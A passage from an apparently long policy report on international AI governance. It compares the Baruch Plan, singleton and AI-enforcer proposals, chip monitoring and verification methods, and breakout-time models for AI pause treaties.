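Neither the American nor the Soviet government was strongly committed to a deal. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years and wanted the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe. Stalin was already determined to build his own. Soviet documents in *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, from the University of Maryland's Digital Archive, show that he followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. In December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for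 the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The US Department of Energy's *International Control* describes the plan as "a dead letter" by early 1947.

ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* says the plan failed because countries were reluctant to give up sovereignty. That reluctance contributed, but the order of concessions would have been a problem even for two governments willing to give up some. Zaidi and Dafoe think that only very different circumstances might have saved the plan, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or equal military power on both sides. The second condition is closer to being met for AI. Scher and colleagues put China about six months behind the United States in 2025, whereas the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States.

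### What its successors for AI keep and drop

The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, a group of ten non-governmental organisations, launched in December 2024. In *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, its convenor, Guerreschi (2025), calls for a new federal organisation of states to manage the dangers of AI and share its benefits. Guerreschi's *Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* divides the proposed organisation into a safety agency that would set and enforce global standards, a public-benefit laboratory, and an IT security agency.

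The coalition keeps Baruch's idea that one body should both enforce the rules and do advanced research. Baruch had argued that the Authority could recognise misuse only if it led the world in atomic knowledge. But the coalition drops the monopoly. *Harnessing AI*, an outline of the plan, describes a laboratory costing more than $15 billion that would be "world-leading or co-leading", alongside global bans on unsafe AI. Other developers could therefore continue legally. This is easier for companies and governments to accept, but it removes the simple test that made Baruch's inspections workable, because an inspector who found a large data centre outside the laboratory would still have to judge whether its AI was unsafe.

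The coalition also wants to negotiate differently. Guerreschi proposed an assembly modelled on the American constitutional convention of 1787, with extra influence for powerful states. Guerreschi warned against letting the United States and China define the treaty alone, arguing that other countries would refuse to obey strict bans they had not helped write. By 2026, however, Guerreschi was trying to persuade President Trump's advisers to support a treaty led by those two countries. That may be the only realistic way to start, but Guerreschi's earlier objection still applies.

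AI is also harder to place under one owner than uranium was. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that governments controlled early nuclear technology, while private companies develop AI and people already use it throughout the economy. An authority that owned all dangerous AI would have to take over some of the world's largest businesses. Controlling chips could provide only some of the protection that controlling uranium does, because someone who steals a finished model needs only enough chips to run it, while someone who steals bomb plans still has to obtain uranium.

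There is still a serious case for a monopoly. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. It also argues that verifying limits on AI may involve problems with no technical solution, so it turns to an international monopoly as an alternative. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) draws the opposite lesson from the Baruch Plan, that partial enforcement aimed at particular dangers may be far more feasible. Both could be right, in which case the measures states would accept would not be enough.

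### The singleton

The most centralised arrangement possible is a singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency could prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, and could control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Baruch's Authority would not have been a singleton, because it would have controlled only atomic energy and a great power could have expelled its inspectors.

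Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic and a dictatorship, either of which could contain many groups with different aims. A singleton could also be something other than a conventional government, such as a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background rules and otherwise leaves people alone. Bostrom also counts a moral code that spreads because its followers treat one another better than they treat outsiders. Jurisdictional certification would put similar pressure on outsiders, on a much smaller scale, by having certified states restrict trade with uncertified ones.

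Any singleton, or single global decision-maker, can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races that no participant can safely leave. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that humanity will eventually form one. This might happen because the public supports it after a catastrophe, or because a single group gains a decisive lead in AI and stops everyone else from catching up.

### The vulnerable world argument

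Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, published in 2019, explains why humanity might need such strong coordination. Suppose that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A ban on physics research would not keep the secret for long, and no government could collect all the glass. Among billions of people, there would probably be hundreds willing to destroy a city. The argument has four premises:

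1. If technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain the means to devastate civilisation. Bostrom's minimum for devastation is the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.
2. States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from carrying out an illegal act.
3. The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
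4. People and governments have varied motives. Many pursue money or power, and a few would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

If all four hold, devastation is extremely likely unless policing within states or governance among them becomes much stronger. Policing addresses dangers that individuals can cause, and governance addresses those that states are tempted to cause. Some dangers require both, because a single country that refused to police its citizens could become a haven for people planning an attack.

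Bostrom argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he does not claim to prove it. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), a reply to an early version of Bostrom's argument, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

**If dangerous AI needs large facilities**, the second premise matters much less. Few extremists could acquire 10,000 H100s, and a capable government could shut down a data centre of that size on its own territory. But governments and companies may still have reasons to take the risk themselves. Bostrom gives an example from the Manhattan Project, where scientists checked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and calculated that it would not. If they had instead found a 1 per cent chance and needed ten more years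 to settle the question, they might have gone ahead anyway for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. A government racing to build superintelligence could reason the same way.

This supports strong governance among the states that have the chips, but it does not by itself require a singleton. Bostrom's argument does not call for power over matters unrelated to AI, so an authority over AI alone might be enough. It is uncertain whether a few governments could manage this without a higher authority. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament.

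The case for policing is stronger if small groups can build or copy dangerous AI. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a month-long training run that takes 10,000 H100s would take only 16 after about six years. A leaked model could be used without new training. Authorities could then no longer rely on guarding a few sites and might have to monitor people. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears cameras and microphones, and software alerts an officer to suspicious behaviour. At $140 per person a year, it would cost less than 1 per cent of world output.

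Cheap AI would justify a world authority only if a small group could also use it to do enormous harm before anyone could stop them. Governments and large companies would have far more computing power, which they could use to repair software flaws or detect new diseases. Bostrom accepts that protective technology can end a period of vulnerability, and he discusses narrower measures, such as having a few monitored companies make synthetic DNA for everyone else. Developers could likewise offer their strongest models only through monitored services, though this would stop working once someone released a copy.

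### AI as an enforcer

Human officials may take bribes, favour their own country or lose interest in enforcing a treaty. In *AGI and Lock-In*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could make institutions far more durable by preserving and pursuing their goals for a very long time. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes how this could work. The founders would write a constitution, train an AGI whose goal was to enforce it, and give that AGI the power to do so. They would keep copies of the AGI in several places so nobody could easily destroy them all. As other AI systems helping with enforcement learned and changed, a reloaded copy of the original AGI would check that they still had the same goals.

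*Treaty-Following AI*, a legal paper, proposes a weaker commitment. States would use AI agents (systems that can carry out complex tasks on their own) that obey orders unless an order would breach a chosen treaty. If a treaty forbade cyberattacks on other members' power grids and a general told an agent to prepare one, the agent would refuse, so there would be no breach to detect or punish.

But the general could give the job to a human team or to an agent without the restriction. So other parties would need to check which agents the government was using, which might expose military secrets. Treaties are also often vague, so the agents would need a way to interpret them. The paper considers using existing international rules on treaty interpretation, or creating special rules and tribunals for these treaties.

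A more basic difficulty is that both proposals assume developers can make AI reliably follow chosen rules. Many AI treaties have been proposed because developers cannot yet do this with the most capable systems. AI enforcement might help maintain an agreement once alignment research has succeeded, which happens around 2040 in Plan A, but it is much less useful for keeping the world safe until then.

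### Permanent oppression, uncorrected errors and consent

If a singleton became oppressive, people could not flee to another state, and no other state could oppose it. Surveillance and loyal AI could also make its rule permanent, and the backup copies in Forethought's scheme would preserve an unjust constitution as effectively as a fair one. Guerreschi acknowledges that many people would rather gamble on superintelligence than accept a treaty that might lead to an authoritarian dystopia.

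Bostrom replies that competition could also end in domination, if one state or company won the race to superintelligence and used it against everyone else. A singleton created beforehand might share the benefits more fairly. This is a good argument against an unrestrained race, but a weaker one against a halt that several states enforce together, which could prevent the race without giving anyone permanent control.

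A singleton could also make an honest mistake and have no way to discover it. Today, a country with a ruinous economic policy can fall behind its neighbours, lose people to them and learn from their success. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could preserve different societies within itself for this reason. That would help with tax or education policy, but less with AI, which the authority would have to control everywhere. If the authority banned a safe method, no country could try it and show that the ban was a mistake. If an AI enforced the constitution, people would need a way to amend it, but whoever controlled the amendments could remove the safeguards.

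A singleton also seems unlikely to form with the consent of the strongest states. In Bostrom's argument, a sufficiently dominant superpower could stabilise the world without consent by imposing rules on everyone else. But he warns against trying to create a singleton by force while other powers can resist. Such an attempt could start the kind of war that the singleton was supposed to prevent.

As a more legitimate route, the Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* recommends a UN process in which the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks help set the standards. A body with broad legitimacy would then certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. Zaidi and Dafoe's history offers some encouragement, because after Hiroshima governments seriously discussed proposals that would normally have seemed extreme. But AI may not produce such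 a visible warning, and Bostrom doubts that states could build the necessary institutions quickly once a danger became obvious.

### Ratings, and powers beyond an ordinary treaty

| Design | Highest power written in | Highest power needed if a capable state refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Force, though the speech left the penalties open | Force |
| Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI | Licensing, in the form of global bans | Force |
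| Singleton | Force | Force to create it; afterwards no state could refuse successfully |
| AGI that enforces a constitution | Whatever its founders grant, up to force | Force |
| Treaty-following AI | None over the state itself | Force, if the state uses other agents or people |

The coalition's rating is uncertain because *Harnessing AI* lists enforcing bans as a task but does not specify penalties. The singleton's rating follows from Bostrom's definition, since an agency that can defeat every threat to its supremacy must be able to use force or something equally effective.

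MIRI's draft treaty also ranks at the top of the enforcement scale, but it lets the United States and China each veto action against itself. The Baruch Plan would have removed this veto in atomic matters. A singleton would remove it in all matters, and no state could leave or build an army strong enough to resist. The singleton could also police individuals directly, without going through their governments, and expand its own powers without states' consent.

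## Which powers appear in every design

The table below ranks the designs by the power they would need if a capable state refused to comply. Where two designs need the same power, the one whose text grants less comes first. "Yes" marks a power that the text grants, and "implied" marks one that the text's limits or threats presuppose. A dash means the provisions described in earlier sections include no such power. The table omits treaty-following AI and an AGI that enforces a constitution because they are ways to enforce an agreement, whatever it limits.

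| Design | Monitoring | Licensing | Sanctions | Seizure | Force | Highest power needed | Who holds the written powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Future AI Lab | – | – | – | – | – | None | Nobody |
| Jurisdictional certification | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | Sanctions to protect markets; seizure or force to stop a dangerous model | National governments, which the IAIO audits |
| Intelsat for AGI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, its own data centres | – | Sanctions for a temporary lead; force for a lasting monopoly | The founding states, by weighted vote |
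| Compute Pause Button | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Seizure if the state depends on locked chips; otherwise force | A national regulator or treaty body |
| Keep the Future Human | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Seizure if the state depends on locked chips; otherwise force | National agencies, later an international one too |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | Force | National governments, on their institutes' findings |
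| Global compute cap (2023) | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | Force | National governments |
| Treaty on AI Safety and Cooperation | Implied | Yes | – | – | – | Force | The parties |
| Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI | Implied | Yes | – | – | – | Force | A global safety agency |
| MAGIC | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | Force | Member governments |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues' laboratory | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | Force | A council of governments |
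| A Narrow Path | Yes | Yes | – | Yes, from companies | – | Force | National regulators |
| Plan A | Yes | Yes | Implied | – | Yes | Force | The United States and China, each against the other |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Force | The United States and China, by consensus |
| Baruch Plan | Yes | Yes | Implied | Yes | Implied | Force | An international authority, with no veto |
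| Singleton | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Force, to create it | The singleton itself |

The four designs just below the European laboratory rank there based on a modest interpretation of their aims. If each had to stop a determined state that had its own chips, all four would need force, and the order would then depend only on the powers their texts grant.

The ranking of *A Narrow Path* is also a close call. Its regulators could seize a company's assets but not a state's, so counting only powers over states would move it down to licensing, level with the 2023 cap. Plan A is marked "implied" under sanctions because chip makers would supply only licensed customers, which would act as a sanction on any country that stayed outside the deal.

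All fifteen designs that impose rules include monitoring and some authority to decide which activities may go ahead. Ten provide for sanctions, seven for seizure and four for force, although on a strict reading all fifteen would need force against a capable state that refused to comply.

### How often each measure appears

Koopmanschap and Barten made a more detailed count in July 2026, recording which measures each of eight documents includes. Four are plans to limit compute: MIRI's draft, *A Narrow Path*, *Keep the Future Human* and the Pause Button paper. The other four study how states could verify an agreement but don't propose a complete one. They include *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

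| Measure | All eight | The four plans | The four verification studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspectors | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Register of chip locations | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Tracking of chip production | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Challenge inspections | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Satellite surveillance | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Approval before training | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Off-switches | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Export controls on AI chips | 3 | 2 | 1 |
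| Gathering chips into monitored sites | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Inspectors and registers appear in far more of the eight documents than advance approval and off-switches do, but all four powers are equally common in the four plans. The verification studies account for the whole difference, because they were written to explain how to detect a breach and had little reason to discuss advance approval or punishments. Scher and Thiergart explicitly leave enforcement aside.

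Some of the marks are debatable. Koopmanschap and Barten record neither advance approval nor an off-switch for the Pause Button, although its chips need a renewed licence to keep working normally, which they list separately as offline licensing. If that licensing counted as both, all four plans would include advance approval and off-switches. The count for gathering chips into monitored sites is also arguably too low, since Scher and Thiergart suggest moving chips into a small number of data centres, as MIRI's draft does.

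No measure appears in all eight documents, but plans that lack one usually have a substitute. *Keep the Future Human* is not counted as having on-site inspectors, and relies on its remote governors instead. The Pause Button has no register of locations, but it tracks chips through production and ties their licences to their location.

A more serious gap is that Koopmanschap and Barten found no method of locating hidden chips in either of those two plans. Both depend on locks, which have no effect on an older chip if its owner has hidden it and never installed the new software.

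The sample is also narrow. It contains no certification scheme, joint laboratory or world authority, and it covers powers only up to detection, leaving out financial penalties and military action. It is better evidence about the details of monitoring than about how popular the stronger powers are.

### Tracking new chips

Monitoring involves tracking new chips from the factory, finding those already sold, and checking how known chips are being used. New chips are the easiest to track because few plants can make them. According to Scher and Thiergart, fewer than twenty factories fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processor, and TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins the two.

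Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would monitor AI chips from the manufacture of the processor and memory through testing, packaging and sale, until the chips were running at a declared site. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Governments would give 14 days' notice before anyone moved chips and update their registers at least every 90 days. A broken chip would count as working until the technical body had certified its destruction. Otherwise an owner could report working chips as broken and use them elsewhere.

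Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. Baker and colleagues suggest following random samples from manufacture to destruction, perhaps with identifiers that are hard to forge. Suppose 1 per cent of the chips on a register are missing. An inspector who looks for 300 of them at random will discover at least one absence about 95 per cent of the time:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Sampling works only for registered chips, so control of the factories matters. Factories that make frontier chips are too large and complex to hide, so secret ones are not yet a pressing worry, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to hold for some years. Scher and Thiergart are less sure about the longer term, since superintelligent AI might find new ways to make advanced chips.

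### Finding chips already sold

Millions of AI chips left the factory before any treaty could track them. Scher and colleagues argue that governments can't ignore these chips, even if new production eventually far outnumbers them, because the danger depends on the absolute number of hidden chips, whatever their share of the world's total. They also doubt that voluntary declarations would be enough, since the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. Governments would therefore have to check the declarations, for instance by interviewing technicians who build data centres.

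It is easier to find out who owns a chip than where it is. The data centres in Epoch AI's catalogue hold only 15 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips, but Epoch AI can link most chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributes 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to other owners, including some smaller companies it can name. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million would still be unaccounted for after more work. Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments with legal powers should be able to find more of the chips.

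Scher and Thiergart advise inspectors to concentrate on the chips rather than rely on spotting suspicious buildings. A state could hide 100,000 chips by spreading them over twenty sites of 5,000 each. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and satellites and power records are unreliable for detecting small sites. Most data centres also do little AI work, so searching for them would send inspectors to many irrelevant places, some of them running classified government networks.

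If the tracking of new chips works, the search for old ones has to succeed only once, when the agreement begins. Scher and colleagues considered staged deadlines instead of a single 120-day one, with ten days for sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents and another thirty for those above 10,000. Staging would let inspectors build up their capacity, but it would give a dishonest government longer to hide its smaller clusters.

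### Checking what known chips are doing

Operators can use the same chips to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model, so inspectors also need to know how the chips are used. The general method is compute accounting, in which an operator logs what its chips did and inspectors confirm enough of the log to show that the unconfirmed chip time is too short for a forbidden training run.

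A lower threshold requires more exact accounts of computing work. At 40 per cent efficiency, 10,000 H100s perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. That is too little to break a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, but less than 1 per cent of it would break MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴, so inspectors who had accounted for 99 per cent of the work could still miss a banned run. Even an honest operator's logs can leave gaps this large, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. A run declared as 10²⁵ FLOP may really take 1.5 × 10²⁵, and a dishonest operator could hide other work in the difference.

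One way to test a log is to repeat randomly chosen pieces of a declared training run and compare the results. This exposes the model and its code, which are a developer's most valuable secrets. The two sides would first have to set up a computing centre that both trusted not to leak them, and would need further tests to catch operators who had faked the saved results.

Power meters reveal less than reading the code does, but an operator might manipulate the readings. If training uses 40 per cent of a chip's capacity and answering queries uses 20 per cent, a government could disguise training as answering queries by running it at half speed. Scher and Thiergart propose letting inspectors read the code briefly while they record the meter readings that permitted work produces. The inspectors would ask to see the code again only if the readings changed.

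MIRI's draft would allow inspectors to require slow connections between chips, which avoid the need to read code. An operator might divide its chips into groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything else. These limits would suit models that produce text but might be too tight for models that handle images or video. Better methods of training across distant sites could also defeat them.

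A violator will choose whichever route is least well guarded, so Baker and colleagues judge a monitoring system by its weakest part. They divide the task into four checks:

- the declared work happened as the operator described it
- that work obeyed the rules
- the declared clusters did no other large job
- no large undeclared cluster exists

By this standard, a plan that thoroughly monitors registered chips but does not look for hidden ones is weak, however good its cameras are.

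### What is ready and what needs years of work

Scher and Thiergart estimated how feasible each method is and how long it would take to prepare:

| Method | Feasibility | Preparation time |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and their owners | High | Under 1 year |
| Inspections that count chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Comparing meter readings with those of permitted work | High | Under 2 years |
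| Chips that prove their location by answering distant servers | High | 2–4 years |
| Chips that can run models but not train them | Medium | 1–4 years |
| Repeating parts of a declared job | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Tamper-proof devices that monitor or restrict chips | Medium | 2–5 years |

These estimates date from November 2024, but a year later Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on secure chips and still expected them to take two to five years. The survey by David (in Somerville) found that the technical tools were not ready in December 2026. Limited funding may be part of the reason. Baker and colleagues report grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for research on tamper-proof monitoring devices, and an expected $2–10 million more for related hardware after that.

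Baker and colleagues, who interviewed eighteen experts, also found that the simplest methods are the most ready. They describe six approaches, each of which could in principle cover all four checks. Three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Governments could start using these three at short notice, and they might work because it is hard to run a frontier project with only a few people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. But a government could pick a small, loyal team, and as AI takes over more of the research, fewer people will know enough to reveal a violation.

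The other three approaches are security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors that measure things such as power. Baker and colleagues expect states could get around all three until research advances. Features inside the chip would reveal the most, but the inspected state might have designed or made the chip itself, and engineers usually cannot repair a flaw in finished hardware. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Replacing four million H100s with safer chips would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each. Taps and sensors look more practical because technicians could add them to existing chips, although precise monitoring might require one device per chip.

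Until such hardware exists, inspectors can compensate with more access. If they can read an operator's code, watch its chips on camera and order it to switch off any cluster they cannot check, they need little new technology. A treaty signed soon would therefore need more intrusive inspections than one signed after several years of research. Monitoring is the lowest power on the scale, but a government might still object more to foreign inspectors reading its leading company's code than to the risk of a trade penalty.

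Inspectors also need a rule for what happens when a government shuts them out. In nuclear non-proliferation, other states can presume that a country that refuses to cooperate is hiding a violation, and Baker and colleagues suggest that AI agreements could allow the same presumption. The International Atomic Energy Agency reports the case, mainly to the UN Security Council, and governments rather than the agency decide how to respond.

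Locked chips blur this division of labour because the same device can detect a breach and stop it. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown to prevent abuse. Alternatively, the inspected state could issue the licences for its own chips while foreign inspectors watched each one. The inspectors could then monitor the chips but not disable them.

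## Breakout time, and how strong enforcement has to be

Detecting a breach helps only if other states still have time to respond. That depends largely on breakout time, which is how long a violator needs to reach the forbidden capability after deciding to break the rules. If breakout takes years, other states can try trade penalties first, but if it takes weeks, they have to stop the project physically or have a way to switch off the chips.

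### The one-year limit in the Iran deal

The best-known agreement built around breakout time is the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers. Its negotiators wanted Iran to need at least a year to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, roughly 25 kilograms. Under an interim deal from 2013, Iran would have needed only two or three months, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the JCPOA*.

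The negotiators gained the extra months by limiting Iran's equipment and materials. Iran had more than 19,000 centrifuges in July 2015. The deal allowed it to keep 6,104, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium, and capped its stockpile of low-enriched uranium at 300 kilograms. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* attributes the one-year breakout time to these two limits together. The limits were expected to keep breakout time at a year or more for at least a decade.

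The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) explains that this estimate covered only the uranium and assumed that Iran would use its declared sites. The US government thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones. Iran would also have had to build the weapon itself, which US intelligence expected to take a year, although Iran could have done this while producing the uranium.

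Iran's one-year breakout time did not last. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. By May 2025, the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated Iran's breakout time at "probably less than one week". Even if Iran had returned to the agreed limits, its breakout time would have been less than a year, because it had learned to run more advanced centrifuges. An AI agreement would have the same problem, because researchers would remember better training methods even after inspectors removed their chips.

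### The basic test

An agreement leaves enough time for enforcement if

breakout time > time to detect + time to decide + time for the response to work

The response window is the part of breakout time that remains after detection, so the last two steps have to fit inside it.

Suppose a government needs 24 months to reach the forbidden capability. Other states discover the project after six months and take two more to agree on a response. That leaves 16 months for a chip embargo and financial penalties, which might persuade the government to stop. If the government needs only three months, it finishes before a six-month discovery. Even if the others discover the project after one month and agree within a week, they have less than two months left. Sanctions are unlikely to change a determined government's mind that quickly, so the others would have to seize the chips, destroy them or use an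 off-switch that was already installed.

This is why drafters try to shorten response time as well as lengthen breakout time. Scher and colleagues hope that the deadlines in MIRI's draft agreement, such as the five days an accused state has to explain itself, are short enough for parties to wait for a ruling before they use force. The draft also suggests that inspectors should be able to travel from an international airport to any declared cluster within 12 hours.

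### How quickly a cluster can break a compute limit

An H100 has a top speed of 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At half that speed, 10,000 H100-equivalents would reach MIRI's ceiling in little more than two days:

10²⁴ FLOP ÷ (10,000 × 0.5 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second) ≈ 200,000 seconds ≈ 2.3 days

The same calculation gives these times for other clusters:

| H100-equivalents | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
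|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15 days | 4 years | 400 years |
| 100 | 2.3 days | 8 months | 64 years |
| 1,000 | 6 hours | 23 days | 6 years |
| 10,000 | 34 minutes | 2.3 days | 8 months |
| 100,000 | 3 minutes | 6 hours | 23 days |

The figures assume the chips work together without extra losses. Using 8-bit arithmetic would roughly halve the times, which is why Scher and colleagues give one week and two years for the smallest cluster.

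A state with 10,000 hidden H100-equivalents could therefore finish a banned run before the end of the five days it has to explain. For a cluster of that size, the draft depends on intelligence agencies finding the chips before the run starts. A cluster of fewer than 100 would be much harder to find, but it would need at least eight months to reach the same ceiling, which would give inspectors and informants more time.

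Declared data centres have the opposite problem. If a government expelled the inspectors, everyone would know within a day, but the government might have a million H100-equivalents at those sites. Those chips could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over two days. Even if other countries detected the violation immediately, they would not have time to impose sanctions, and might not even have time to meet to discuss them.

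### Why nobody can calculate breakout time for superintelligence

All these figures estimate how soon a violator could cross a legal limit. Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, so the figures can't show how soon a violator could build it. Scher and colleagues give this uncertainty as a reason for setting their ceiling low. The Iran negotiators had an advantage because physicists knew roughly how much uranium a bomb required.

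Breakout time is highly uncertain, partly because it depends on how much compute superintelligence would take. If it took 10²⁶ FLOP, a project with 10,000 H100-equivalents could do the final training run in about eight months. If it took 10²⁸, the run would last 64 years on the same hardware. Experiments and failed attempts would add time, while existing AI systems might speed up the project's research. Better algorithms would reduce the compute required each year.

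Drafters therefore need a wide margin. If they want at least a year of breakout time, and their estimate could be three times too long, they have to aim for three years. They can also concentrate on what they can measure, such as the number of chips a violator could use. Halving that number doubles the length of the training run, however much compute the run requires.

### How a pause can shorten its own warning time

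The time available to respond can shrink even while every state follows the rules. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Gan (2026), shows this with a model of two rivals, a leader and a follower six months behind. They agree to stop improving their AI for 36 months but continue their safety research. Throughout the pause, their computing power doubles every six months.

If the follower starts cheating on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up with the frozen leader. This is longer than its six-month lag because the follower gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from the leader's methods, and it has less to copy as the gap closes. If it starts cheating after a year of compliance, it has four times as much compute and needs 8.6 months. After two years it needs 5.7 months, although neither side's AI has improved in the meantime.

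Gan defines the response window as this catch-up time minus any delay in responding. The window starts when the cheating starts, so it also has to include the time needed to detect the cheating.

The model then asks whether each government would rather comply. Gan gives a government 2.5 points for a pause that both sides keep, 3.2 for cheating without a response, and 1.0 for an open race. If monitors catch the cheating in time, the other side resumes development and both are back in the race. Cheating does not pay if the chance *p* of detection in time is high enough:

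*p* × 1.0 + (1 − *p*) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5, so *p* ≥ 0.32

Governments can raise the chance of finding a secret project in time by paying for more monitoring, but neither will spend more than the 1.5 points it gains from avoiding the race. At the price Gan assumes, this buys enough monitoring to discover a secret project after 18 months on average. Monitors then need a window of at least 6.89 months to have a 32 per cent chance of finding it in time. The follower's window falls below this after month 18.9, so the two governments would no longer both agree to continue the pause.

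Changing the assumptions moves that date considerably:

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which both would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Follower verifiably matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Resuming development takes one month | 14.8 |
| Resuming development takes two months | 10.9 |
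| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

Matching safety research helps because it makes the pause safer and so more valuable to both sides. With cheaper monitoring, the model stops at month 31.8 because by then a cheat could not catch up before the pause ended.

The last row matters for the United States and China because their access to chips could become more equal. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and neither government would pay for that much at Gan's original price. Halving that price would make an agreement possible again, at least at the start.

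These numbers illustrate how the problem works; they are not forecasts. Gan chose the payoffs and the price of monitoring without evidence, and took the follower's lag and catch-up time from the AI Futures Project. The basic example also fixes the leader's window for cheating at 12 months. If growing compute shortened that window too, cooperation could end after month 12.4.

The model sets a low standard for enforcement. At the point where cheating is no longer worthwhile, a secret project still has a 68 per cent chance of escaping detection in time. Lowering that chance to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would take about three and a half times as much monitoring as either government would buy. A government that feared extinction might pay for more, but Gan's example does not assume such high stakes.

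The punishment in the model is also only a return to the race. This requires no enforcement power beyond monitoring, and it may be enough for two governments that mainly want to avoid falling behind. But a renewed race would defeat the purpose of a treaty like MIRI's, which aims to prevent superintelligence. The threat may not be credible either. When Gan assumes that a race carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe, the leader would at first prefer to keep waiting after the follower cheats. Its threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less dangerous.

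### Ways to lengthen breakout

**Destroying chips** would have the largest effect. Scher and colleagues estimate that if states dismantled existing AI chips and the industry that makes them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Other states could then begin with sanctions and keep force in reserve for years, so the agreement would depend much less on military threats. But people would lose the AI services that run on those chips. Scher and colleagues think inspectors can track chips well enough that the longer breakout time is not clearly worth this loss.

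Stopping production would work more slowly. AI chips usually last only a few years, so the world's stock would shrink as they wore out, but a government could still break out with the chips it already had. MIRI's draft takes the milder approach of letting the Executive Council cap yearly production at enough to replace old chips and allow modest growth. In Gan's model, the window shrinks only because compute grows during the pause, so a strict cap would address the cause.

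Under the draft, parties can normally buy chips from one another, but selling chip-making equipment requires the consent of the whole Council. Otherwise a country could join, build up its own industry and then leave with the capacity to produce chips for many years.

Keeping methods secret would also help. In Gan's model, the follower takes 12 months to catch up with the leader. Halving the rate at which the follower absorbs the leader's methods raises that to 14.9 months, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as hardware controls might do, raises it only to 13.3. This adds to the case against Plan A's open research.

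Breakout time also depends on which models exist when an agreement starts. Scher and colleagues warn that AI able to automate much of AI research could make up for limits on hardware by finding more efficient algorithms. Deleting the most capable models would set violators back, but they could still start from the best model that people had already downloaded.

Moving data centres to a third country, as Plan A would, speeds up the response to a violation because other states can confiscate or destroy the chips without entering the violator's territory. It does not slow a training run. Off-switches allow an even faster response. With either measure, other states might cope with a breakout time of weeks, but neither would help against chips that the violator had hidden at home.

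### Withdrawal as an announced breakout

A government can also escape the rules by leaving the agreement. Withdrawal clauses usually require notice, which gives the remaining parties time to respond before the restrictions end. The protection this provides depends on what the departing state is allowed to take with it.

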